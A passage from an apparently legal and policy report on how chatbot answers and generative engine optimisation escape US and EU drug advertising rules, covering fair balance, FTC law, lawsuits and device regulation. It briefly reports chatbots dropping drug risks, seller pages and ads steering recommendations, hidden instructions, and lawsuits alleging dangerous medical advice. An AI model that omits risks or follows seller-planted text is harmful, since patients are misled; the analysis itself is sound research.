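A chatbot can keep to a drug's approved uses and still mislead a patient by describing the benefits and leaving out the risks. US law tries to prevent this in drug advertising by requiring fair balance between the two. The requirement applies to what a drug company publishes, but a chatbot can remove much of that balance when it rewrites the text.

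### What the rules require

Congress gave the FDA authority over prescription drug advertising in 1962, and a year later the agency began requiring advertisements to state risks. The FDA's current regulation, *21 CFR Part 202*, is most detailed about the brief summary, which must disclose each specific side effect, warning and contraindication in the labeling that is relevant to the advertised use. A company generally may not replace several named effects with a vague term such as "blood dyscrasias", which covers a group of blood disorders.

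When the FDA judges fair balance, it considers whether typography, headlines, contrast and white space make the risks about as easy to notice and read as the benefits. The fair balance requirement applies to the entire advertisement, so an accurate list of risks at the bottom does not make up for a misleading claim at the top.

The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) set five standards for the major statement, the summary of the most important risks in radio and television advertisements. Companies have had to meet them since November 2024. The statement must use plain language, its audio must be at least as easy to understand as the rest of the advertisement, and it must be free of distracting sounds and images. On television, the risks must also appear on screen as they are spoken, in text that is easy to read. In an FDA study, viewers understood the risks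 better when they could read and hear them at the same time. The study did not find that cheerful images reduced understanding, and the agency relied on other research to justify the limit on distractions.

A drug's website counts as promotional labeling, so it must come with the full prescribing information instead of a brief summary. In webinar slides, FDA (2024) applied fair balance to promotional labeling as well as advertising.

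### From a lawful page to a short answer

Suppose the website for brand A, the hypothetical migraine drug, reports that patients taking it had four fewer migraine days a month, compared with two fewer for those on a placebo. The same screen lists 12 risks: two groups of people who must not take the drug, three serious warnings, two interactions with other medicines and five common side effects. A link at the top leads to the full prescribing information, and the page complies with the law.

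A patient asks an assistant, "How well does brand A prevent migraine?" The assistant finds this page and four others. To save space, its software divides the pages into passages and keeps those that best match the question. It keeps the trial result, the instructions for taking the drug and the common side effects, but drops the passage about liver damage because it does not mention migraine. The model then combines passages from all five pages into one paragraph, and the patient asks for a shorter version.

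| Stage | What remains about brand A's risks | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Company's page | All contraindications, warnings, interactions and common side effects | 12 |
| Passages given to the model | Common side effects | 5 |
| First answer | Drowsiness and nausea | 2 |
| Shorter answer | "Ask your doctor about side effects" | 0 |

The benefit of four fewer migraine days can easily stay in the text at every stage, because it answers the patient's question. The numbers in the table are invented, but the steps are ordinary for an assistant that searches the web. The company's page stays lawful throughout, and, as an earlier section explained, the company is probably not responsible for the independent assistant's answer.

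The page's design does little to preserve fair balance, because software that extracts plain text can lose the bold type, the border around a boxed warning and the position of the risks beside the benefits. The link to the prescribing information helps only if the chatbot follows it.

GEO can make the separation worse. Myall advises writing passages that make sense by themselves, so a chatbot may select a passage about benefits that mentions no risks. The FDA's regulation deals with a similar problem in magazines. If an advertisement runs over several pages and puts the risks in a separate part, each page or spread must include them or point prominently to where they are. The regulation does not mention passages on a website, but a company could follow the same principle by putting the most important warning in every passage about benefits. A pointer such as "see safety information below"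 would not help if the chatbot's answer left that information out.

### What can put the risks back

The model may be able to list brand A's risks from its training, or it may retrieve the approved labeling from DailyMed. Developers can also train models to mention serious risks without being asked. The chatbot in the Sichuan trial attached warnings to most of its mentions of medicines, so an assistant may be more cautious than an advertisement. But the trial did not measure how many of a drug's listed risks the patients learned.

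These protections are probably weakest for new drugs, which the model's training text may not cover. Much of what the assistant retrieves about them may come from the manufacturer or from news reports based on its press releases. The official labeling is available, but the assistant has to find it and use the right part.

The answer also depends on how the patient words the question. "Can I take brand A with my blood pressure tablets?" should lead the software to the passage on interactions. A patient who doesn't know that interactions are possible won't ask about them, and fair balance exists partly to protect that patient.

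Researchers could measure the loss by using the approved labeling as a checklist and counting the risks each answer includes, with separate scores for contraindications, serious warnings, interactions and common side effects. They would also need to count the benefits. If an answer includes two of the page's three benefit claims but only two of its 12 risks, it has kept 67% of the benefits and 17% of the risks. An answer that left out most of both would be incomplete but less one-sided.

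A perfect score on the checklist shouldn't be the goal, because in a short answer, naming the two groups who must not take brand A matters more than listing five mild side effects. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) point out in *Coming Soon* that the FDA has given companies similar advice about the brief summary in print advertisements for consumers, recommending that they concentrate on the most important risks instead of listing them all.

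### Disease pages that name no drug

An unbranded page about migraine has no risk information for a chatbot to drop, because the page claims no benefit for a drug that would need balancing. The FDA's 2024 slides use the example of an invented company, ACE Pharmaceuticals, that sells an allergy tablet. The slides distinguish claims about the tablet from disease awareness, in which the company discusses seasonal allergies without mentioning the tablet.

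A page can make a product claim without naming the brand, because the FDA's definition includes suggestions about a drug as well as explicit statements. If brand A were the only migraine tablet that patients take once a month, a page urging them to "ask about once-a-month tablets" would clearly identify it, while a page saying only that several preventive treatments exist would not. Cases in between depend largely on how many drugs fit the description and how closely the page resembles the company's branded material.

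The exemption makes unbranded pages attractive for GEO. The company can write short, direct passages without warnings, and it does not have to file each revision with the FDA as promotional material. It can also reach people earlier, since someone who asks "Are four migraines a month too many?" may not yet know the name of any preventive drug.

If the assistant then adds brand A's name from another site, it has no duty to add the drug's risks, although the company would have to include them in an advertisement. The patient may learn only that they need treatment and that brand A is an option.

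### The crackdown since September 2025

In his *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, signed on September 9, 2025, President Trump argued that such advertisements can mislead people about risks and favor expensive drugs over cheaper generics. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he told the health secretary to increase the amount of risk information in advertisements and the FDA to enforce existing law.

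The same day, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, along with about 100 cease-and-desist letters about specific ads. A week later, it had published 40 untitled letters and 35 warning letters, according to *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (Levy and Wicks, 2025). Untitled letters are milder than warning letters. In all of 2024, the FDA's promotion office, OPDP, sent only five untitled letters, according to *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

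The campaign has publicly focused on commercials, but its letters have more often concerned websites. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies. The bureau counted 296 letters about promotion that the FDA sent to drug companies between September 9, 2025 and September 30, 2026. Of these, 212 were warning letters, 201 of which concerned branded websites. Television advertisements were named in 52 of the 296 letters, and 48 of those were untitled letters.

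Chatbots can retrieve branded drug websites, so if a company adds a missing risk after receiving an FDA letter, a chatbot can find the correction. But the correction may come late because the FDA rarely approves promotional material in advance. A chatbot could repeat a misleading page for months before the FDA acts, and a developer could collect the page as training text in the meantime.

In its 2026 letters, OPDP has paid particular attention to the overall impression an advertisement leaves. *Beyond The Fine Print*, a Life Science Leader column by three lawyers, cites a February letter in which OPDP objected to Novo Nordisk promotion that emphasized good results without enough context about important risks. The lawyers stress that the legal standard is not new. Under it, a company can state every required risk and still break the rules if music, images or pacing make the risks seem unimportant.

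The same test would suit chatbot answers, because a reader remembers an answer as a whole rather than its individual sentences. An answer with three paragraphs of benefits and a final "side effects are possible" leaves a favorable impression even if every sentence is true. But OPDP can apply the test only to a company's own communications.

### The plan to end adequate provision

Since 1969, the adequate provision option has let broadcast advertisers refer the audience elsewhere for the full labeling. Drug commercials became common only after 1997, when the FDA explained how companies could use this option.

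In July 2026, the government's regulatory agenda listed a proposed rule that would remove the option. Television advertisements would then have to include the full brief summary, which fills several pages for many drugs. The FDA planned to publish the proposal in December 2026. It planned to finish the rule by mid-2027, according to News/Media Alliance's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*. According to *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026), the rule was still "in the early stages" in mid-November. The proposal did not appear to be public by early December.

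It is unclear whether the rule would cover digital media. EMARKETER's *Trump agenda pushes for full safety disclosures in drug ads* notes that the agenda's summary mentions radio and television but not digital channels. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, says digital advertisements use the same exemption.

Supporters and opponents largely agree that the rule would reduce drug advertising on television. The consumer group Public Citizen says that broadcast drug advertising was extremely rare when companies had to include the full brief summary. Jason Cober, the former OPDP project manager, told Eglovitch (2026) in *Experts* that drugs with very few risks might still fit into a commercial, but that the cost would be prohibitive for most companies. The FDA expects the rule to cost more than $100 million a year and possibly end some product advertising.

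The FDA and its critics disagree about whether patients would be better informed. The FDA argues that adequate provision lets companies leave out vital safety information. Critics reply that few viewers could follow several pages of risks read aloud. Cober cited a 2018 study by FDA staff. It found that telling viewers where to get more information did not harm their understanding of a drug's benefits and risks, and that a notice saying the advertisement did not include every risk might be effective. Such a notice would also suit a short chatbot answer, because the patient would know that the list of risks is incomplete.

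### A ban and the First Amendment

In July 2026, Public Citizen asked the FDA to ban direct-to-consumer advertising of prescription drugs altogether, arguing that warning letters arrive too late and that there is too much online promotion to monitor effectively. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban drug advertising in all media.

The petition cites considerable evidence that patients' requests affect prescribing. In a 2005 study, actors posing as patients with symptoms of depression or a milder stress-related condition visited doctors. Those who asked for a drug were more likely to receive an antidepressant, whether they named an advertised brand or asked only for something that "might help". Because both kinds of request had an effect, the study is more direct evidence for the effect of asking than for the effect of advertising. A chatbot that suggested a drug could prompt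 patients to make the same kind of request.

The petition's legal argument is weaker. It relies on section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets out what prescription drug advertisements must contain, including specific requirements for consumer advertisements, such as the major statement on television. It is hard to read a law that sets rules for advertising to the public as permission for the FDA to forbid all such advertising. Congress could change the law, but a ban would still face a First Amendment challenge.

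The planned rule would face one too. Lawyers interviewed by Eglovitch expect drug companies, advertisers and broadcasters to argue that it amounts to a ban. Under the *Central Hudson* test described in the previous section, the government could probably show a substantial interest in accurate drug information easily, but it would have more trouble showing that the rule advances that interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Opponents can point to the 2023 standards for the major statement, which make risks clearer without requiring a full list. They may also argue that the FDA is acting arbitrarily if the longer list would make advertisements harder to understand.

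The FDA could reply that it is requiring companies to disclose facts rather than silencing them. Courts often review such requirements more leniently than bans. That defense would be stronger if the final rule allowed a brief summary short enough to fit into a commercial, because the rule looks more like a ban the more it works by making advertisements unaffordable.

### Whether the money would move to chatbots

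If television became too expensive, drug companies might spend more on influencing chatbots. Patients would then see fewer advertisements with mandatory warnings and more chatbot answers that don't have to include them. The companies would have the motive and the means to shift their spending this way, but the available figures provide little evidence that they are doing so.

According to VAB, drug companies cut their television advertising by 4% in 2025, to $6.9 billion. Over the same year they increased their digital advertising by 21%, and it reached $18.7 billion. Television spending therefore fell by about $0.3 billion, and digital spending rose by about $3.2 billion. Even if all the money cut from television had moved online, it would account for only about 9% of the digital increase. The crackdown also began more than eight months into 2025.

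Other figures do not show drug companies abandoning television either. In May 2026, VAB reported that their television spending had jumped 53% after the crackdown, although Rijo found that some of VAB's figures in May and November did not match. In July, EMARKETER reported that drug companies had not yet significantly changed their television spending. It forecast that the shift to digital channels would continue and that the new rule would probably accelerate it. However, it expected social media platforms such as YouTube to benefit and did not mention chatbots.

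None of these totals separates spending on chatbots from other digital advertising. They probably omit much GEO work, because companies pay for it through agency fees and staff salaries. Pfizer moved its "AI discoverability" work in-house seven months after the crackdown began, but the rapid growth of chatbots gave it a good reason to do so anyway.

Drug companies also can't move their television budgets straight into prescription drug advertisements in ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not accept them. They could spend the money on Google search advertisements, disease awareness campaigns or web content. However, a television commercial can lead viewers to ask a chatbot about brand A by name, and fewer people might do so if the company stopped advertising on television.

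A final rule would allow a better test. Researchers could compare companies that had relied heavily on television with similar companies that had not, and see whether the first group increased its GEO staff, agency contracts and unbranded publishing faster. They would need records from before the rule, since companies may start preparing as soon as the FDA publishes its proposal.

The crackdown may have a more immediate effect within digital marketing. Because most warning letters concern branded websites, a cautious company has reason to put more effort into disease pages and journal articles, which assistants also retrieve. It could do this without cutting its television budget.

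## Rules for AI companies and for sellers outside prescription drug advertising law

A person with migraine can buy a magnesium supplement without a prescription, sign up with an online clinic or follow the advice of a paid influencer. The fair balance rules cover few of these sellers, because Congress wrote them for companies that make, pack or distribute prescription drugs. The others mainly have to comply with the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", as Chambers notes. The Act also applies to companies that run AI assistants.

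### Truth, evidence and disclosure

The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice, and it does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead them. Sellers must have evidence for a claim before they make it. For a claim that a product treats or prevents a disease, the FTC usually expects controlled trials in people. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld most of an FTC order against a pomegranate juice company that had claimed benefits against heart disease and prostate cancer. The court agreed that such claims needed a randomized trial but refused to require two for every claim.

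A seller can also break the law by giving others the means to deceive customers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold shops underwear with labels such as "Natural Wool", although some of it was only 10% wool. The shops knew this, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a supplement seller that publishes a false claim for chatbots to repeat. It would not have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was the seller's own advertisement, which is the main difficulty under drug advertising law.

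Supplements do not need FDA approval. A seller may describe how an ingredient affects the body's normal functions if it has evidence and adds a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. If the seller claims that the supplement treats or prevents a disease, the FDA can consider it an unapproved drug. The table applies both agencies' rules to invented examples.

| What the magnesium seller publishes | Likely position |
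|---|---|
| "Magnesium supports normal muscle function" | Lawful with evidence and the disclaimer |
| "Prevents migraine attacks" | The FDA can treat the product as an unapproved drug, and the FTC can demand trial evidence |
| The muscle claim under the heading "How do I stop getting migraines?" | Probably an implied claim to prevent migraine |
| A "best migraine supplements" site that the seller secretly owns | Deceptive, even if every fact on it is true |

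GEO makes the implied claim in the third row more likely, because agencies advise companies to build each passage around a question that patients ask. An assistant can also create the implication by itself if it takes the muscle claim from an ordinary product page to answer a question about migraine, and it may drop the disclaimer. The seller would then have a good defense, unless it had designed the page to produce that answer.

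Influencers must disclose any payment, free product or other connection to the seller that could affect how much people trust their recommendation. The FTC expects the disclosure to be hard to miss, and it can act against both the influencer and the seller. This duty covers the influencer's post, but a chatbot that summarizes the post may leave out the disclosure.

Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including ones written with AI, and review sites that a seller controls but presents as independent. Courts can fine companies that knowingly break it. The rule could apply to some of the tactics Wen and colleagues tested, which presented a seller's page as independent advice.

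### Telehealth firms and compounded drugs

Some telehealth firms advertise prescription drugs, arrange online appointments and pass the prescriptions to a pharmacy. These firms can argue that the manufacturer's advertising rules do not apply to them because they do not make, pack or distribute the drugs. The FTC Act still applies to them. In 2025 the FTC took action against NextMed, which sold online weight-loss programs, over misleading prices, unsupported weight-loss claims and fake reviews. NextMed agreed to pay $150,000.

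Many of these firms have sold compounded versions of weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies prepare themselves. The FDA does not check a compounded drug's safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. Congress once banned pharmacies from advertising particular compounded drugs, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban on free-speech grounds in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). Since 2013, federal law has instead treated a compounded drug as misbranded if its advertising is false or misleading.

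In February 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall complained to the FDA about a commercial for compounded weight-loss drugs that was due to air during the Super Bowl. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Advertisements* (2025), they objected that the minute-long commercial disclosed no side effects. A notice that the FDA had not approved the products appeared in small type for only three seconds. In March 2026, the FDA sent letters to 30 telehealth firms about their marketing of compounded weight-loss drugs.

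The FDA has since asked Congress for more power, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FDA pushes for broader powers*. Under its proposal, a compounded drug would be misbranded if its advertising did not clearly state that the FDA had not evaluated it, left out necessary risk information, or compared it misleadingly with an approved drug. A separate provision would cover consumer advertisements for prescription drugs if the advertisements lack fair balance and give a misleading impression of a drug's approval, uses or benefits. According to the firm, this provision depends on an advertisement's content, not on who placed it, which could make it harder for telehealth firms to avoid.

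Durbin and Marshall also introduced the Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Ads Act (S. 652) in February 2025. The bill would let the FDA send warning letters to influencers and health care providers who make false and misleading statements about approved or compounded drugs, and fine those who do not comply. It would cover promotional social media posts as well as advertisements, if the influencer or provider could benefit financially.

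The bill would also expand Open Payments, a federal database where drug companies already report payments to doctors. Manufacturers would have to report payments to telehealth firms and influencers, and telehealth firms would have to report payments to influencers. Researchers could then check whether a seller had paid the people whose posts assistants cite. The newsletter's summary mentions no similar duty to report payments to AI companies or GEO agencies.

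The bill is not law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in spring 2026 that the Senate had referred it to the health committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is retiring then, so a new version would need another lead sponsor.

### Promises that answers are independent

An AI company that neither makes a drug nor acts for the drug's maker has no duty of fair balance, but the FTC Act applies to the company's own statements about its assistant.

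The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective, but it sold higher positions to lenders. It agreed to pay $350,000. An AI company would be doing much the same if it promised independent medical answers while selling placement in them.

An AI company might promise that advertisers cannot influence its assistant's answers, only for a fault to let drug advertisements into the model's input. The FTC could treat the promise as deceptive even if the company had believed it, because the agency does not need to prove intent. It would need evidence that the advertisements changed some answers, which it could get by running the same questions with and without the advertisements. It could probably show easily that the promise mattered to users, since few people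 would knowingly take medical advice from an advertiser.

The FTC would have a weaker case if the influence came from web pages, which a promise about paid advertising does not literally cover. It would have to argue that reasonable users took the promise to mean that sellers had no influence at all. An AI company can reduce this risk by explaining that some of the pages its assistant retrieves come from companies with products to sell.

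An AI company that secretly took money to name a supplement would probably deceive users even if it had made no promise, because users expect an assistant to label its advertisements. FTC staff have long told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. If the company took money to recommend a drug that Medicare covers, the Anti-Kickback Statute could also apply.

The FTC's powers and willingness to act are limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's usual way of getting refunds directly from a court, so a company's first deception may lead only to an order about its future conduct. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

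### What the states allege about medical advice

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have been more active against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the cases and use the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children.

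The states cite medical advice as an example of physical harm, along with encouraging violence and suicide. It also bears on their claim that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Iowa's suit accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions amid reports of false medical advice (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Nebraska is suing under its general consumer protection and deceptive trade practices laws and a newer law on online services for children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026).

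In response to a lawsuit by eight states, OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

These accounts of the suits describe dangerous advice, not advice influenced by a seller. A state could use the same laws against commercial influence by relying on OpenAI's promise that advertisers cannot shape answers, but it would have to show that advertisers had shaped them. New York's investigation may come closer to the issue. The state has demanded documents about OpenAI's advertising practices and its handling of health data, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

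### Injuries and product liability

People harmed by following bad advice can sue for themselves. In May 2026, the family of a college student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that the student could add the allergy medicine Benadryl. In another case, a Florida man accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

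Under product liability law, a company can be responsible for a defective design or a missing warning even if it took reasonable care. But courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a guide to wild mushrooms was not liable to two people who became severely ill after relying on it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

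The distinction between design and ideas could help a patient harmed by commercial influence. If an assistant recommends a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy because its software lets a seller's text outweigh the approved labeling, the patient can blame the software's design, but would still have to show that the flaw caused the injury. For a prescription drug, the AI company could point to the doctor who approved it. A supplement buyer may not have consulted anyone else.

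A patient who gets an expensive brand instead of an equally good generic has lost money but suffered no injury. Product liability law generally does not cover such losses, so the patient would have to rely on consumer protection law. This limits the use of product liability law against commercial influence, since the advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment mostly shifted models from one acceptable drug to another.

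### Whether Section 230 protects a model's text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a patient generally cannot sue a forum over another user's bad medical advice. However, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information counts as its provider and gets no protection for it.

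A chatbot's answer usually looks like the AI company's own content under this definition, because the model generates the wording. The company could respond that the claims came from other people's web pages. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If an assistant quotes a supplement seller's false claim exactly and attributes it, the company has a reasonable argument for protection. If the assistant omits the words "in mice" from a seller's claim and tells a patient that the supplement works, the model has created the harmful part. Courts have not settled how the law applies to chatbots.

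Section 230 probably protects an AI company better against complaints about advertisements than against complaints about its chatbot's answers. When a supplement seller writes a false advertisement that appears below an answer, the seller has provided the content. But OpenAI's model writes the introduction to each advertisement, and its automated tool can rewrite headlines, so OpenAI may be responsible for any false claim they add.

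The protection does not cover an AI company's own promises, which are the basis of many of the state claims. It also does not block federal criminal prosecutions, such as those for kickbacks.

### When the assistant could be a medical device

A general chatbot is usually not legally a medical device, because its developer does not intend it for a medical purpose. But if OpenAI marketed a feature for choosing a migraine drug based on a user's medical records, the FDA would have a strong argument that the feature was a device.

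Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals, work from medical information without analyzing images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Under its January 2026 guidance on this exclusion, the FDA also considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A tool that shows doctors three migraine drugs with links to the evidence could qualify, but the same tool for patients could not, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

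In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA proposes judging risk by how strongly a function directs the user's actions and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples: advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to recognize a mistake.

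The FDA's discussion paper sets no policy, and the agency did not address whether it has the legal power to adopt these ideas. The paper also leaves open which AI functions count as devices. Comments closed on October 19, and Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

Neither the criteria for the decision-support exclusion nor the tests proposed in the discussion paper directly address commercial influence. The criteria do not cover who paid for a recommendation, but a secret payment could still matter, because a doctor cannot properly review the basis for a recommendation without knowing that a drug company paid to change it. Software whose recommendations were secretly paid for might therefore lose the exclusion and count as a device.

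The discussion paper lists ten areas for testing, including medical knowledge, resistance to hidden instructions, and consistency when a tester rewords a question. These tests could catch a seller's hidden text or a dangerous recommendation. But a tool that always recommended an advertiser's drug over other suitable ones could pass them all, because its answers would be medically acceptable and consistent. The FDA could check for this bias by adding a test like the Mount Sinai experiment.

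The paper's ideas about changes after approval could also help. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognizes that a device can change when its developer alters how it retrieves information, and is considering which changes should need its permission. Ranking a sponsor's studies higher would alter retrieval in this way. But none of this would apply to a general chatbot that is not a device.

### Suits by competitors

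A competitor may have the strongest reason to challenge a slanted chatbot answer. The Lanham Act lets a company sue over false or misleading claims in commercial advertising that harm its sales or reputation. Patients cannot sue under the Act because the Supreme Court limited such suits to commercial injuries in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). In 2025, Eli Lilly, which makes the weight-loss drug Zepbound, sued telehealth firms under the Act for their marketing of compounded versions of the drug's active ingredient.

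Suppose the maker of brand A states on its website that the drug works faster than brand B, and assistants repeat the claim. Brand B's maker would have to prove that the claim was false or misleading, that it deceived or was likely to deceive many readers, that it could affect their choices, and that brand B lost sales or reputation as a result. If the claim is plainly false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If it is only misleading, brand B's maker usually needs a survey to show deception, and a survey would be difficult to conduct when every patient receives a different answer.

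If brand B's maker had tested the same questions every week with the software that agencies use for GEO, it could show that assistants began to favor brand A after the page appeared. It could then repeat the test with the page removed from the search results. It would still have to connect the answers to lost prescriptions, because doctors may have switched drugs for other reasons.

A suit against the AI company would be harder to win, because an ordinary answer is not an advertisement for something the AI company sells. A secret payment from brand A's maker would make the answer look much more like commercial advertising. Prescription drug cases face a further obstacle because courts often refuse to hear Lanham Act claims that would require them to decide questions Congress left to the FDA. A competitor can instead complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that judges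 advertising disputes, but according to Chambers, self-regulatory codes have no legal authority.

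## Countries that ban advertising prescription drugs to the public

The European Union and the United Kingdom, unlike the United States, forbid companies to advertise prescription medicines to the public. They define advertising by a message's purpose, which makes more of the content that companies write for chatbots unlawful.

### The European definition

The EU's main law on medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC, defines advertising as any "door-to-door information, canvassing activity or inducement" meant to encourage people to prescribe, supply, sell or take medicines. Member states must ban advertising of prescription medicines to the public, but companies may advertise them to doctors.

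The definition does not cover official labeling and package leaflets, or correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine. It also excludes factual announcements, such as safety warnings, if they make no claims for the product. Information about health or disease is exempt only if it contains no reference, "even indirect", to medicines.

Companies may advertise most non-prescription medicines to the public, but under tighter limits than in the United States. For example, an advertisement for ibuprofen may not suggest that the drug works as well as or better than another medicine. A comparison table, a format that GEO agencies recommend, could therefore be unlawful in such an advertisement even if all its figures were correct.

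The EU is replacing the directive. National governments adopted the reform in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026), and the European Parliament gave final approval on November 25. Many of the new provisions will apply only after a 24-month transition, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so the current rules still matter.

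The proposed new directive defined advertising as "any form of information, activity or inducement designed to promote" medicines, according to Financier Worldwide's *Update to the European rules on advertising medicinal products*. That wording fits websites and chatbots better than "door-to-door information" does, but a regulator would still have to show a promotional purpose. The compromise text also lets member states ban all advertising of unspecified medicines, according to Mondaq's *EU Pharma Package advertising compromise proposal*.

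### A journalist with no link to the seller

Frede Damgaard, a Danish journalist, had once prepared information material on Hyben Total, a rosehip product that Denmark classified as a medicine. Sales stopped in 1999, when the authorities refused to approve it. In 2003, Damgaard wrote on his website that its rosehip powder was supposed to relieve the pain of gout and osteoarthritis, and that the product was on sale in Sweden and Norway. A Danish court fined him. He appealed, arguing that he did not work for the maker, had no interest in its sales and had not been paid for the information.

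In *Damgaard* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that information from a completely independent person can be advertising. The directive's definition emphasizes the purpose of a message and does not specify who must send it. The message does not have to be part of a business activity. The judges left the Danish court to decide whether Damgaard's text was promotional, taking into account his relationship with the maker, the nature of his activity and the content of the message. If it was, his conviction could be a proportionate limit on free speech.

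The case concerned an unapproved medicine, but the same definition applies to the ban on advertising prescription drugs. If the maker of brand A, the hypothetical migraine drug, publishes a page urging the public to take it, the page is unlawful whether or not a chatbot retrieves it. A GEO agency or an enthusiastic blogger could also break the law, even if they were not acting for the maker. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA must connect a drug advertisement to the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor.

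An AI company therefore could not defend a chatbot's answer just by showing that it had no link to the drug's maker. But Damgaard chose to write about one product and said where it was available, whereas an assistant that names brand A in reply to a question about migraine has an obvious purpose other than promotion, which is to answer the question. A regulator would have a much stronger case if the AI company had taken money to name brand A, or earned a commission from an online pharmacy that the answer linked to.

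The exemption for correspondence might also help the AI company if a court accepted that a chat is correspondence. It would fit an answer to "What are brand A's side effects?" better than an answer to "How do I stop getting migraines?", because the second question is not about a particular medicine.

### Approved labeling on a company's website

The drug maker MSD put information about its prescription medicines on a public website, and a rival, Merckle, took it to court in Germany. According to a document from the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, the German court asked the European judges whether the advertising ban applied to information that the regulator had seen during approval, that every buyer would receive anyway, and that only people who looked for it would find.

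The European Court of Justice's *MSD Sharp & Dohme v Merckle* (2011) allows a company to show a medicine's packaging on such a site and to reproduce the approved leaflet or product summary in full and verbatim. The ban applies if the company selects or rewrites the information in a way that only an advertising purpose can explain. The judges also treated information that reaches users unasked, such as in a pop-up window, as a sign of advertising, unlike information that users look for.

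GEO consists largely of selecting and rewriting information, so the ruling affects it directly. The table shows how the ruling would apply to hypothetical public pages about brand A.

| What the maker publishes | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The complete approved leaflet | Lawful |
| The complete leaflet, with neutral tags that help software find each part | Probably lawful |
| The leaflet's section on uses, without the section on side effects | Probably advertising |
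| A short passage headed "How well does brand A prevent migraine?" | Probably advertising |
| The complete leaflet, with a hidden tag reading "best migraine drug" | Probably advertising |

An assistant that retrieves a drug's complete leaflet will usually shorten it. When a manufacturer leaves out the side effects, the omission is evidence of a promotional purpose, but an assistant may omit them simply to shorten a long document. The patient may then read only about the benefits, possibly without anyone having broken the law.

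The judges' distinction between information users seek and information they receive without asking is also hard to apply to chatbots. A person who asks how to prevent migraine attacks has looked for advice but not for brand A. If the maker of brand A published only the complete leaflet, it could reasonably argue that it had complied with the judgment and that the assistant had determined which users saw the information. That argument would be weaker if the maker had designed the page to get assistants to mention brand A when answering general questions.

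### Promotion that names no medicine

In 2016, the Latvian pharmacy company Euroaptieka offered 15% off any medicine to customers who bought at least three products. The health inspectorate banned the promotion under a national rule, and the company argued that the EU's advertising rules covered only specific medicines.

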